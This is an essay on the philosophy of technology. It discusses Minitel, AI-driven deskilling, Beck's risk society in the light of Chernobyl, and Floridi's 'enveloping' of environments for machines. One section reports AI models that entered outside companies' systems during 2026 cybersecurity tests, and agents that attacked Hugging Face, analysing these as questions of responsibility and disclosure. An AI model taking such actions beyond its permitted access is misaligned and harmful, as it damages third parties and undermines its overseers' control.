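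Users therefore added a major function to Minitel without displacing the original one. Feenberg thinks this changed the meaning of the whole system, since the profits from messaging paid for experiments in education, health and news. The telephone company later offered a mailbox to everyone with a terminal. His claim that ordinary people "overrode the intentions of planners" is still a stretch, because the planners got their directory, their data services and millions of terminals from French factories.

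### What the state kept

The telephone administration controlled the network that every service had to use. Hart (1988), in *The Teletel/Minitel System in France*, notes that it could approve or refuse the private services on its billing system, the Kiosque. After newspapers lobbied, the state at first admitted only publishers. Entrepreneurs got round this by printing fake newspapers, which people called the "ghost press", according to IEEE Spectrum. The administration was usually happy to connect them, and kept a third of their revenue.

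The network's operator had much less reason to resist messaging than its official plans suggest. Users paid by the minute, so someone who chatted all evening brought in far more revenue than someone who looked up a train time. Service companies had the same incentive, so they hired *animatrices*, often young men posing as women, to keep customers online, and some used bots to lure people from one chat room to another. Part of what Feenberg describes as human communication was therefore a product that companies sold. A review in Inference points out that the archives of the messages no longer exist, so nobody can say how large that part was.

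When the chat services became a political embarrassment in 1987, the government adopted a code of conduct, charged different rates for different types of service, promoted business use and set up an advisory committee by a decree of 24 October. The Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 5275* shows the limits of these powers, quoting a Paris court that found in July 1988 that no existing law allowed it to punish the director of a service. In the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 2278*, the deputy Christine Boutin alleged that the administration owned at least 30 per cent of some companies that hosted pink messaging. If she was right, the state was earning money twice from a use it officially deplored.

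Users won their clearest victory in a smaller dispute, over a feature engineers added in late 1984 that saved the last page a person had visited. Newspapers warned of Big Brother, people returned about 3,000 terminals in protest, and the administration dropped the feature. This fits "democratic rationalization" better than the chat services do, because the public forced a change that the operator had not wanted and did not profit from.

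Minitel thus supports Feenberg's claim that the uses of a technology remain open after its launch. It gives weaker support for calling this "democratic". Users had a large say in what the network was for, but the state kept control of who could connect and what they paid. Although the terminals were free, people with higher incomes and more education were much more likely to use them.

Borgmann might add that Minitel was a typical device because it hid its machinery, required almost no skill, and supplied company without the trouble of going out. He and Feenberg could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether anonymous chat was a new form of social life or a poor substitute for it.

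### AI assistants and the loss of skill

AI assistants fit Borgmann's pattern well in some ways. They deliver an essay, a computer program or a medical opinion without the work it used to require. Borgmann observed that "friendly" microcomputers showed how wide the gap had become between a function everyone could use and machinery almost nobody understood. With today's language models, even the developers cannot fully explain how a system arrives at an answer.

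The comparison also fits less well because a furnace has one purpose, whereas an AI assistant can either write an essay for a student or question the student about a draft. Its design and use should therefore determine whether it removes a skill or exercises one. Several recent studies allow a rough test of this.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out possible growths during bowel examinations. They looked only at examinations done without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before the AI was introduced and in 22.4 per cent in the three months after.

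This result is worrying because these doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and the change came quickly. But the study was observational. The centres' total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have missed more because they were busier. The patients examined without AI may also have differed in ways the researchers did not measure.

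*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on learning by two researchers working with the AI company Anthropic. Fifty-two mostly junior programmers completed tasks with a software library they did not know, half of them with an AI assistant, and then took a test. The group with the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the group without it 67 per cent. The assistant did not make people significantly faster. Those who mostly handed the task over to it scored worst, while those who asked it to explain things did about as well as people who had worked alone. Participants chose how to use the assistant, however, so those who asked for explanations may already have been better learners.

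Bastani and colleagues (2025) varied the chatbot's design in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. They assigned nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students to practise mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a version that gave hints and withheld answers, or with no AI. The ordinary chatbot raised marks during practice by 48 per cent, but in a later exam without AI, its users did 17 per cent worse than students who had practised without AI. The hint-giving version raised practice marks by 127 per cent, and its users did not do significantly worse in the exam.

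Borgmann's description matches the ordinary chatbot, which delivered the commodity, correct answers, and took away the engagement through which students learn. But the version with hints ran on the same underlying model and avoided most of this loss with a few instructions and some help from teachers, so the loss did not follow from the technology as such. This is close to what Feenberg would predict, and substantivism has trouble making this kind of distinction between designs.

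Companies and students may not choose the better design. A student who wants to finish homework quickly will prefer a chatbot that gives answers, and a company that withholds them may lose that student to a rival. A school can change this by supplying the tutor itself or by giving more weight to exams taken without AI. For programmers, the trade-off may be less severe than it seems, since the people in Shen and Tamkin's experiment gave up some learning without saving much time, though a faster assistant would make the choice harder.

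### Have users changed an AI system?

Minitel's users changed a network that had an official purpose. ChatGPT never had such a definite purpose, so its users cannot easily subvert it. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025), a study by OpenAI and academic economists, found that messages unrelated to work rose from 53 per cent in mid-2024 to more than 70 per cent a year later. Only about 2 per cent of all messages concerned relationships and personal reflection. People mostly asked for information, practical advice and help with writing, all of which the company advertised. Sex and companionship have not taken over ChatGPT in the way they seemed for a time to be taking over Minitel.

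A small group of users did win a temporary concession. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, an older model that some people had become attached to. After an outcry, it restored the model within days for paying customers. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again six months later, in February 2026, having said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. Minitel's users could move to another chat service when one closed, because thousands of independent companies ran their own computers on the network, but nobody outside OpenAI could keep GPT-4o running.

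Public pressure has had a more lasting effect on companion chatbots. In November 2025, Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, stopped offering open-ended chat to people under 18. Bereaved parents had sued it, and legislators were considering restrictions. Most of the people who forced this change were not users, and some users opposed it. The change still counts as what Feenberg calls democratic rationalization, because people affected by a system made its operator serve an interest it had neglected.

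Open-weight models are closer to Minitel's decentralised services, since people can retrain them for purposes their developers did not foresee. In one respect these people are freer than Grétel's hackers, who still depended on the state's network and its billing. Yet few people have the skills or equipment to retrain a model, so open weights give power mainly to programmers and companies.

### Essence and incentives

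Substantivists and writers on structural risk both describe harm that nobody intended. No one set out to break up the life around the family stove, and the Polish doctors, if the study is right, lost some skill while using a tool meant to help them find cancer. Punishing a wrongdoer or repairing a fault would not help in either case. Recent warnings about gradual disempowerment describe the same kind of harm, in which people slowly lose influence to AI systems that nobody meant to put in charge.

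Substantivists trace the harm to the nature of modern technology, or to an outlook that comes with it, while Zwetsloot and Dafoe trace it to incentives, which vary by situation and which people can sometimes change by acting together. The substantivists' own examples often fit the second explanation better. Heidegger describes a forester who walks the same path as his grandfather but now works for the profits of the lumber industry. Sturt loved the old way of making wagons but brought in machines anyway, because his trade was changing and a wheelwright who refused them would probably have lost his customers. Neither man needed to see the world as standing-reserve to behave as he did.

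The incentive explanation is also easier to test than enframing. If incentives explain the loss of skill, hospitals that pay for regular practice without AI should see less of that loss, and so should schools that reward independent work. It is hard to think of a result that would count against enframing, since Heidegger could interpret a successful reform as a more efficient way of managing people. But he had a point when he wrote that the will to master technology grows more urgent "the more technology threatens to slip from human control". A hospital that measures its doctors' skills only to maintain a reserve for when the computers fail is treating those skills as stock.

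The practical difference appears when nothing goes wrong. Suppose the AI that finds growths in the bowel became better than any doctor and never broke down. Someone concerned with structural risk would have little to object to except the hospital's dependence on the AI's supplier. Borgmann would still see a loss, because the doctors would no longer practise a demanding skill that had connected them with their patients. Many of those patients would accept that loss for a lower risk of cancer, and it would be hard to argue that they were wrong.

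## Chernobyl and responsibility for manufactured risk

While Borgmann wrote about what people lose when their machines work well, the German sociologist Ulrich Beck wrote about the damage industry does in normal operation and why so few people ever have to answer for it. His book *Risk Society* (Beck, 1992) first appeared in German in 1986, the year a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, and sold about 60,000 copies in five years. *Revisiting Risk Society* (Lübken, Gallini et al., 2011) notes that Beck had conceived the book a few years earlier, and that the reactor accident he mentions in the first chapter is Three Mile Island. But Chernobyl, which spread an invisible danger across much of Europe, was the kind of event he had described.

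That chapter, *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution* (Beck, 1986), argues that industrial societies used to fight mainly over how to share wealth. Once most people in a rich country have enough to eat, they also begin to fight over who should bear the dangers of producing that wealth. Beck thought West Germany had been entering this stage since the early 1970s.

### Risks without a track record

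The British sociologist Anthony Giddens reached similar views largely independently. *Risk and Responsibility* (Giddens, 1999) distinguishes two kinds of risk. External risks, such as sickness or unemployment, strike individuals unexpectedly but happen often enough across a population for an insurer to calculate them. Manufactured risks come from the growth of human knowledge, especially science and technology, and people have little past experience from which to calculate them.

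Giddens's example was BSE, a brain disease that British cattle caught from industrial feed. Speaking in 1998, he thought humans might turn out to be unaffected. Britain has since recorded 178 deaths from the human form of the disease. Evidence about a manufactured risk can therefore accumulate, so the term better describes a stage in what people know about a danger than a permanent type of danger.

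Beck argued that the usual ways of handling risk, including insurance, fail for such dangers. Private insurers do cover nuclear plants up to a limit, so his claim that none does is too strong. But many countries cap what a plant's operator must pay after an accident, and governments often commit to cover part of the rest. Private insurers are therefore willing to cover a small accident but not the worst one.

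National borders do not protect people from manufactured risks. Rain deposited radioactive caesium from Chernobyl on the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. The British government expected its restrictions on selling sheep to last about three weeks, but lifted the last of them only in 2012. The Soviet Union had not joined any treaty on nuclear liability, so British taxpayers compensated the farmers.

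The farmers also struggled to establish where the contamination had come from. In their introduction to Beck's book, Scott Lash and Brian Wynne report that many suspected Sellafield, a nearby nuclear plant. Scientists said they could distinguish its caesium from Chernobyl's, but the farmers had to take this on trust from experts whose predictions had already failed. Some farmers were also reluctant to accuse Sellafield because their relatives worked there.

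### How nobody comes to be responsible

Beck called the result "organized irresponsibility", a phrase from the subtitle of his 1988 book. As Giddens explains it, people and organisations certainly cause these dangers, but no one is specifically accountable for them.

Responsibility for a manufactured risk is hard to assign partly because many parties contribute to it. Beck asks who is to blame when fertiliser and pesticides contaminate the soil. Farmers spread them, but European farm policy pushes farmers to produce as much as they can. Chemical companies sell the products, and the authorities license them on scientific advice. Each can blame another, and Beck concludes that nobody is responsible when everyone is complicit in this way.

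The law then requires a victim to prove that one particular contributor caused the harm. Suppose a child living near twenty chimneys develops a cough that could have several causes. Her parents may show that children cough more when the air is dirtier, but they cannot show which chimney made her ill. A court that applies a stricter standard of proof will recognise fewer dangers, even though the air is just as dirty.

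Beck contrasts German law with Japanese courts, which accepted statistical links between pollution and disease. In the Yokkaichi case of 1972, for instance, a court held six companies jointly liable for asthma around an industrial complex. The contrast is good evidence that victims' difficulties come partly from legal rules, which a country can change.

Experts also set limits below which pollution counts as acceptable. Parents in Germany found that children had attacks of croup when sulphur dioxide briefly reached 200 micrograms per cubic metre of air. The legal limit was twice that level and four times what the World Health Organization considered acceptable. Officials averaged readings from polluted districts with those from leafy suburbs, so the average could fall within the limit even when the air in some streets exceeded it.

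Beck's best argument against these limits is that regulators set them one substance at a time, whereas people take in many together. His claim that an acceptable level is just a licence to poison people is less fair. Almost anything is toxic in a large enough dose, so a regulator who refuses to set limits must either ban most of the chemical industry or leave it alone.

### Counting the dead

By August 1986, the accident had killed 31 people, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). Nearly all of them were plant workers and firefighters. Most later deaths would come from cancer, often decades afterwards, and estimates of their number differ enormously.

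In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and the governments of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, predicted up to 4,000 deaths. Higher estimates followed in 2006 from the WHO, from Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues at its cancer research agency, and from the British scientists Ian Fairlie and David Sumner. The Russian biologist Alexey Yablokov and colleagues published a far higher estimate in 2009.

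| Estimate | People counted | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl Forum | About 600,000 of the most exposed clean-up workers, evacuees and residents | Up to 4,000 |
| WHO | The same people and about 5 million in other contaminated areas | Up to 9,000 |
| Cardis and colleagues | Europe | About 16,000 by 2065 |
| Fairlie and Sumner | The world | 30,000 to 60,000 |
| Yablokov and colleagues | The world | 985,000 by 2004 |

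All but the last of these use a similar method. They add up the doses people received and multiply the total by an estimated risk of fatal cancer per unit of dose. Fairlie and Sumner started from a worldwide total of about 600,000 person-sieverts, a unit that multiplies the number of people by their average dose. With a risk of 0.05 to 0.1 deaths per person-sievert, this gives:

600,000 × 0.05 = 30,000 deaths

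600,000 × 0.1 = 60,000 deaths

The calculation assumes that even a tiny dose carries a proportionate risk. Many regulators accept this as a precaution, but nobody has confirmed it at very low doses. The UN's scientific committee on radiation declines to predict deaths among people who received such doses. Low and high estimates can both be reasonable because they count different people.

Yablokov and colleagues instead compared death rates in more and less contaminated regions and attributed the difference to fallout. This method is much weaker because death rates rose across the former Soviet Union in the 1990s for other reasons, including poverty and alcohol, which did not affect every region equally.

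More time will not settle how many people the accident killed. Of the 5 million people the WHO added, roughly a million would die of cancer anyway, so another 5,000 deaths would raise the total by half of one per cent. Doctors could not tell which deaths the radiation had caused, so courts could not compensate the families on the usual standard of proof. Thyroid cancer in people exposed as children is an exception, because it is normally so rare that thousands of cases among those who had drunk contaminated milk stood out, though few of these patients have died.

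The dispute supports Beck's view that whoever decides which people to count greatly influences how large the public thinks a disaster is. Many critics distrusted the Forum's figure because one of its leading members, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), exists partly to promote nuclear power.

### From the operators to the reactor

The official account of who was to blame also changed. In August 1986, the chemist Valery Legasov led a Soviet delegation to an IAEA meeting in Vienna. According to Physics Today's *Soviets Assess Cause of Chernobyl Accident* (1986), the delegation's report heavily blamed the reactor staff for breaking operating rules. Legasov told journalists that the designer's only guilt was failing to foresee "the awkward and silly acts of the operators".

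An IAEA advisory group based its first report on this account. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the group accepted that the reactor had weaknesses but thought only flagrant violations could have turned them into a disaster. The next year, a Soviet court sentenced the plant's director and five others, but none of the reactor's designers stood trial.

The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) revised the group's earlier view after new Soviet studies. According to the IAEA's summary, the report shifted the emphasis from the operators to the faulty design of the control rods and safety systems, and also found failures in how the Soviet nuclear industry managed and regulated safety. Control rods are supposed to slow a reactor down, but at Chernobyl their graphite tips could briefly speed it up, so pressing the emergency shutdown button in the wrong conditions could make matters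 worse. Engineers had noticed the problem at a reactor in Lithuania in 1983.

This was only a partial reversal. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why the Chernobyl reactor failed* reported that the Soviets at the Vienna meeting had named major design deficiencies as well as human error. They had admitted, for example, that steam bubbles in the core could cause a sudden surge of power.

Anatoly Dyatlov, the senior officer on the night, went further than the IAEA and blamed the design alone in *How it was* (1991). He had served four years in prison, so he had a strong motive to blame the design. But he also mentions that the electricity grid's dispatcher had delayed the shutdown because another power plant was late in starting up. The delay contributed too, because it left the planned test to a night crew who had not expected to run it.

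Chernobyl does not fit organized irresponsibility perfectly, because people went to prison for it. Giddens's explanation is that blame may land almost anywhere when a society has no good way to assign responsibility for manufactured risks. Soviet courts punished the people closest to the explosion, but another 13 reactors of almost the same design were producing electricity elsewhere. More careful crews would have made those reactors safer, but until engineers changed the design, a tired or badly informed crew could still have repeated the accident.

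### Three objections to the theory

Critics object that older societies also made their own risks, for instance by felling forests and fouling rivers. Beck anticipated this objection and replied that explorers such as Columbus took personal risks, while nuclear fission threatens everyone. He added that people in a medieval city could smell the danger, but people today need instruments to detect radiation.

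Columbus is a poor example of purely personal risk, because the diseases that followed his voyages killed a large share of the people of the Americas, who had taken no part in the decision to sail. Londoners could smell the Thames, but they could not see the bacteria in it that gave them cholera. The ability of a few organisations to knowingly threaten whole continents does seem new. It makes the question of responsibility more pressing, but it does not require a sharp break between modern societies and all earlier ones.

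A second objection is that risk still follows class. Mythen (2005), in *From 'Goods' to 'Bads'?*, revisits Beck's claim that the distribution of "social bads" such as environmental damage has displaced the older politics of jobs, healthcare and wealth. Beck summarized the claim as "poverty is hierarchic, smog is democratic". He conceded that risks still tend to fall on poorer people, who live nearer to factories and have less money to move away. But he argued that risks are becoming harder for anyone to escape, because rich and poor drink from the same water supply and a farmer who profits from chemicals eventually ruins his own soil.

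Chernobyl only partly supports the idea that manufactured risks affect rich and poor alike. The fallout reached both, but the clean-up relied heavily on conscripts and reservists, and villagers who lived on their own milk and wild mushrooms took in more caesium than people who bought food from elsewhere. People with more money or choice could avoid some of the harm, even in areas with the same fallout.

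The most serious objection is that Beck cannot decide whether danger is real or a product of social definition. He writes of children turning blue from polluted air, which is a real harm, but also that risks and perceptions of risks "are not different things, but one and the same". In his defence, he says that risks are "both real and unreal", because a risk includes damage that has already happened and damage that people only expect. An expected disaster can change what people do today, even if it never comes.

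This explains why perceptions matter, but it does not make them the same as risks. Caesium remained in Cumbria's hills regardless of what anyone had predicted. A more defensible version of Beck's claim is that social definitions affect who gets compensation and who gets blamed. His account of organized irresponsibility does not require a stronger claim.

### When a contractor's test goes wrong

In the summer of 2026, weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, other developers disclosed that their models had entered outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. A contractor, Irregular, had run the tests, and an error in its setup had given the models internet access.

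Meta confirmed its case on 5 August, after a press report. Gold (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, quotes a Meta spokesperson attributing the incident to "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Irregular said this was the same problem Anthropic had disclosed the week before, that nothing remained to be fixed, and that it was writing a paper on how to run such tests safely. Meta promised a full account once it had the facts.

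Google's models entered three companies' systems in May. According to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*, Irregular told the developers in late July, but Google confirmed the breaches only in September, again after a press report. Google said it had informed the three companies and the authorities. Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* adds that Google reported no harm, did not regard its model as misaligned, and had worked with the contractor on changes to its testing.

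The law seems to have required little disclosure. The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* says the US government's new framework for testing the cybersecurity of advanced models is voluntary. California has required developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state since January 2026, but the law defines these largely by death, injury, catastrophic harm or a model's deception of its developer. A breach with no injuries would probably fall outside that definition. The main federal law against hacking covers intentional access, and intent would be hard to prove against a company that had not known its model was online. A breached company could still sue for negligence, but it would have to show a loss.

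Unlike smog, the incidents had only a few contributors, who had contracts with one another, and investigators could trace what had gone wrong. Proving the cause was not the main obstacle to holding anyone responsible.

Beck's account of thresholds fits better. Google said it had no need to announce the incidents because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Google, whose model had entered other companies' systems, was therefore also judging whether the public should know, and the contractor that had made the error was writing the guidance on avoiding it. Both may have acted in good faith, but outsiders could not easily check their judgement because the affected companies remained unnamed.

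Like the Soviet delegation's explanation in 1986, "misconfiguration" refers to the last mistake before the accident. A source quoted by Gold pointed to an earlier cause, saying that more capable models require more complex tests, which leave more room for error. Several rival developers had also relied on the same contractor, so one mistake affected them all.

### Who should answer?

Someone taking Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural perspective would focus on this second explanation rather than on punishing a culprit. That is useful here, because dismissing one engineer at Irregular would not make the next test any simpler. But the perspective does not help decide who should compensate the breached companies.

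Beck's concept of organized irresponsibility adds that institutions also produce the lack of anyone to blame. They can set standards of proof, acceptable levels and disclosure rules differently, as they did in Japan. Beck was also suspicious of explanations that stop at "the system". He thought they let people keep doing something without taking personal responsibility, as if they were obeying a law of nature. A company that answers every question about its conduct by pointing to the race with its rivals is using structural risk in this way.

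His theory shows how responsibility disappears among many contributors, but it does not specify how much each should bear. It also explains less than the structural perspective does about why companies take the risks.

The two approaches work best together, since liability changes the incentives that the structural perspective describes. If the law held developers and testing contractors jointly liable for what a model did during a test, Meta would have had a stronger reason to check Irregular's setup, and a breached company could have sought damages from either without first proving whose mistake it was. But such a rule might discourage developers from testing dangerous abilities or disclosing breaches. A legislature could reduce that problem by requiring them to do both.

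## Warehouses, roads and websites rebuilt for machines

The pollution Beck wrote about changed people's surroundings as a by-product of industry. People also change their surroundings on purpose so that a machine can work in them, which the Italian philosopher Luciano Floridi calls enveloping. He took the word from industrial robotics, where a robot's envelope is the three-dimensional space in which it can reach things and work successfully.

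The simplest example Floridi gives in *What the Near Future of Artificial Intelligence Could Be* (2019) is a dishwasher. It works because engineers built a waterproof box around the few things it can do. At a kitchen sink it would be useless, since it has no hands and cannot see a dirty plate. Floridi explains this by distinguishing two ways a task can be hard. A complex task takes many computational steps or a lot of memory, while a difficult one takes skill, such as fine control of the fingers. Tying shoelaces is simple but difficult, and washing a large pile of dishes is complex but easy. Machines handle complexity much better than difficulty, so engineers do well to turn difficult tasks into complex ones by rearranging the surroundings.

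Enveloping used to be confined to appliances and factories. In *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, Floridi (2011) argued that it had spread to homes, offices and streets, and that the world was becoming an "infosphere" suited to machines of limited ability. The infosphere is his term for the whole environment of information, online and offline, that people share with digital systems. Floridi (2013) added that these technologies have become "environmental forces", though people still think of them as tools.

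Floridi also warned that people may end up adjusting to the machines because that is "the best, or sometimes the only, way to make things work". People who buy only dishwasher-safe cups do this in a small way. He thought such adjustments tolerable when little is at stake, or when they are temporary and a better design is on its way. Whether people should accept a change therefore depends a good deal on whether they can reverse it.

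### Fenced floors and mapped streets

Amazon bought the robot maker Kiva Systems in 2012 and said in mid-2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot. In many of its warehouses, flat robots slide under shelves and carry them to workers, navigating by codes on the floor. *Towards Robotic Things in Society* (2019) describes another method, in which beacons around a building give robots their exact position.

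Amazon pays for all this and could remove it without asking anyone outside the company, though at considerable expense. A fence keeps people off the robots' floor, and a technician who goes in wears a vest that makes nearby robots slow down or stop. Most workers stand at stations around the edge, where the robots' deliveries help set the pace. In 2020 the Center for Investigative Reporting found that serious injuries were about 50 per cent more common in Amazon's robotic warehouses than in its others. Amazon disputed this reading of its records, and the two kinds of warehouse may have differed in other ways. The robotic warehouses are still a plausible example of what Floridi feared, because workers repeat the one movement the robots cannot make, alongside machines that can run without rest.

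Driverless taxis have a much less visible envelope. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs its cars only in areas it has mapped in detail. It served 14 cities by early September 2026 (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). In late October it announced nearly 250 more square miles of coverage across five places where it already operated (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026).

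In 2019 Floridi wrote that driverless cars would become a commodity once we could envelop the environment around them. He could imagine a driverless shuttle at an airport, but not a driverless school bus in his village, where the driver has to cope with snow and country roads without a signal. But Waymo's cars already drive among cyclists, pedestrians and human drivers on streets that nobody rebuilt for them, and one of its new cities is Denver, where it snows every winter.

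Waymo's cars still depend on a lot of preparation, including the maps, the boundary, the permits and a remote team. The team helped cars at 161,824 stops in California between July and September 2026, or about once every 200 miles (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Waymo also took its cars off freeways for more than two months and let them return at the end of July.

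Waymo bears most of the burden of this, but some falls on other people, because 47.9 per cent of the miles its cars drove in California that quarter had no rider aboard, and an empty car takes up as much road as a full one. Liberal.gr's *Waymo* mentions concern in San Francisco that police or firefighters sometimes have to deal with a stuck car. The service excludes anyone who lives or wants to travel outside the boundary, but it doesn't take the street away from people who were already using it. It has also been easy to undo so far, as the freeway pause shows.

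*Achieving Ethical Algorithmic Behaviour in the Internet-of-Things* (2019) counts dedicated lanes for self-driving cars as a kind of envelope and gives reasons in their favour. Simpler surroundings produce fewer unexpected situations and let engineers write more complete rules, and people learn to keep out of the way, as they do with trams. Americans went through a similar change when ordinary cars arrived.

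### How pedestrians lost the street

In 1910 people in American cities crossed the street wherever they liked, and children played in it. Cars were worth buying because they were fast, but that speed endangered everyone else on the street. Well over 210,000 Americans probably died in traffic accidents in the 1920s, and in cities about three quarters of the dead were pedestrians.

The historian Norton (2007) argues in *Street Rivals* that people had to change their minds about what a street was for before engineers could rebuild streets for cars. Judges and juries mostly sided with pedestrians. In 1921 an Illinois judge struck down a city rule requiring them to cross at right angles or on crosswalks. Many people wanted to slow cars down instead. In Cincinnati in 1923, 42,000 people, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for a law requiring cars to have a device that shut off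 the engine at 25 miles per hour. Local car businesses ran a large and well-funded campaign against the law, and voters rejected it by about seven to one.

The vote frightened the industry and its allies, who called themselves "motordom". They decided they had to win the car a rightful place in the street and make pedestrians responsible for their own safety. To help do this, they used the word "jaywalker". A jay was a country bumpkin, so a jaywalker was someone who did not know how to walk in a city. Safety campaigns had been popularizing the term for years. In Syracuse in 1913, a man in a Santa suit denounced careless pedestrians through a megaphone, and in Grand Rapids in 1921, Boy Scouts handed them cards explaining what they had done wrong. At a parade in New York, a slow Model T repeatedly bumped a clown playing a jaywalker.

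Factories had used the same method. As new laws made employers liable for industrial accidents, safety posters featured "Otto Nobetter", a fictional worker who maimed himself every week through his own stupidity. By 1930 most Americans agreed, some grudgingly, that streets were mainly for cars, and engineers spent the next four decades rebuilding cities on that basis.

In *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders*, Norton denies that a democratic majority chose this or that a free market produced it. The Cincinnati result is awkward for his claim, though one side had far more money and the question was about engines, not about who could walk in the road. Another historian, Scott Bottles, argues that the Los Angeles public chose to make driving easier as an alternative to mass transit. Both may be right, because people can want cars without agreeing to all the restrictions that cars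 bring for pedestrians.

The new understanding of the street took little to create, and people could still have reversed it in the early 1920s. After the road-building, it had technological momentum. It now also appears in software. In 2018, Uber's self-driving car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. US accident investigators later found that the system's design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians.

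Driverless taxis could revive the old dispute. If pedestrians learn that a driverless car will always stop, they may step in front of it freely, and a company whose cars are often held up would have a reason to ask for fences or fines. California has so far moved the other way, and since 2023 its police may stop a jaywalker only when there is an immediate danger of a collision.

### Websites for agents

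An AI agent can use a web page made for people or a version prepared for machines. Developers have proposed several ways to prepare one. A site's owner can add a file called llms.txt, which describes the site in plain text for language models, though it is unclear how many AI systems read it. Engineers at Google and Microsoft have proposed WebMCP, which would let a site offer an agent functions such as flight search, so that the agent would not have to find the right button. OpenAI has advised site owners to add the labels that blind people's screen readers rely on if they want its browser's agent to understand their pages.

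Preparing a place for machines can make it better for people too, as in this last case. Many owners had neglected those labels when only disabled people were asking for them.

Site owners pay to rebuild their sites for machines. A large shop can easily afford this, while a small one will probably leave it to the company that hosts its store, and that company gains influence as a result. A shop that refuses may lose customers who buy through an AI assistant, and its refusal will hardly slow the trend. The pressure to rebuild is therefore structural by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test.

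Some website owners want to keep machines out. A newspaper earns no advertising revenue when an agent reads an article and passes on a summary. In 2025 Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for a large share of websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers, and Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over an agent that shopped on its site. Publishers and shops are in a stronger position than pedestrians were, because they own the sites that the machines visit.

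This preparation is the easiest of the three to undo, because an owner can delete a file or a function in minutes. Undoing it would become much harder if companies came to expect agents and stopped maintaining the version for people, or closed the telephone line that people without an assistant still use. They would then have to hire and train staff again to restore these services.

### When machines need less help

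Agents that operate ordinary screens are the most direct test of Floridi's thesis. Anthropic released one in October 2024 and OpenAI followed in January 2025. The agent takes a picture of the screen, decides where to click or what to type, and then takes another picture to check the result. On OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks in everyday computer programs, people completed about 72 per cent of the tasks, and the best system when the test was released in 2024 completed about 12 per cent. By early 2026, developers were reporting scores close to the human one. Most of these figures come from the companies themselves, and the test uses a simulated computer that is reset for each task, which is easier to work on than a cluttered personal laptop.

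Floridi can reply that, as he wrote in 2019, more sophisticated machines need less enveloping. He could add that a screen is more orderly than a kitchen, but software designers arranged it for people, years before screen agents existed. If every orderly place counts as an envelope, no evidence could count against the claim that AI succeeds only where people have prepared the environment for it. It seems fairer to count only changes that people make for the machine's sake. By that standard, screen agents are a counterexample to the claim, and Waymo's cars are a partial one.

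The evidence from housework is less clear. Floridi doubted that humanoid robots would do our ironing, and expected box-like machines such as FoldiMate, a laundry folder, to do it instead. FoldiMate closed in 2021, and several companies are now building humanoids for the home. Floridi may be wrong, but neither approach has yet become the usual way to iron or fold laundry.

Researchers could measure how much an agent depends on its envelope. *Quantifying Natural and Artificial Intelligence in Robots and Natural Systems* (2014) writes C(α, E) for the intelligence of an agent α in an environment E, and notes that a highly enveloped machine is intelligent only in its own surroundings. If E is a prepared environment and E′ an ordinary one, the agent's dependence is roughly:

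C(α, E) − C(α, E′)

Nearly all of a dishwasher's ability depends on an environment prepared for it. Researchers could measure this dependence in an AI agent by setting it the same tasks twice, once through functions written for agents and once through the ordinary screen. If the difference in performance shrinks towards zero as models improve, agents no longer need a prepared environment for that kind of work.

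Companies may still find it worth paying to prepare their systems for agents, because an agent that calls a function usually finishes sooner and more cheaply than one that studies a series of screenshots. They will go on doing so as long as the saving exceeds the cost, but they are under less pressure than if agents couldn't use their systems otherwise. A small shop that changes nothing would still get some customers through a capable agent, whereas a less capable agent would have passed it by.

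Enveloping also extends to data and rules, as Floridi suggests in a 2019 article. The rules of chess define every legal move, so DeepMind's AlphaZero could generate 44 million practice games in nine hours by playing against itself. The rules of football only restrict an activity people already did, so a program cannot produce real matches from the rulebook. Floridi used "enveloping" to mean making a process more like chess. AI companies now do this when they train agents in imitation shops and offices where a program can check whether the agent completed the task.

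Employers can do the same to a workflow. Programmers already write instruction files for coding agents and automatic tests that catch the agents' mistakes. This does little harm, and the instructions may also help new colleagues. The danger is greater where a program can check only part of the job. A hospital that wanted agents to manage its nurses' notes might ask nurses to tick more boxes and write fewer sentences, and the nurses would then focus more on what fits in a box. This kind of enveloping would be easy to miss because there would be no fence or lane to see.

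Better AI might even need more enveloping of another kind, to protect what is around it. A dishwasher's box makes it useful, but it also keeps the hot water off the kitchen floor. An agent that can operate any screen can also reach accounts and files its user never meant it to touch, so the user has more reason to limit what it can open and spend. However, *Achieving Ethical Algorithmic Behaviour in the Internet-of-Things* warned that envelopes can be restrictive and that their value for ethical problems was still unproven.

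### Which direction does enveloping add to?

Zwetsloot and Dafoe asked how AI affects the structure in which people make decisions, and how that structure affects AI. Enveloping adds mainly to the first question. In their examples, AI changes the situation through what it does well, such as tracking submarines, whereas enveloping changes it because of what AI does badly or expensively, and can begin before the system works. A city that fenced its pavements for driverless cars would change how everyone walks even if the cars never arrived.

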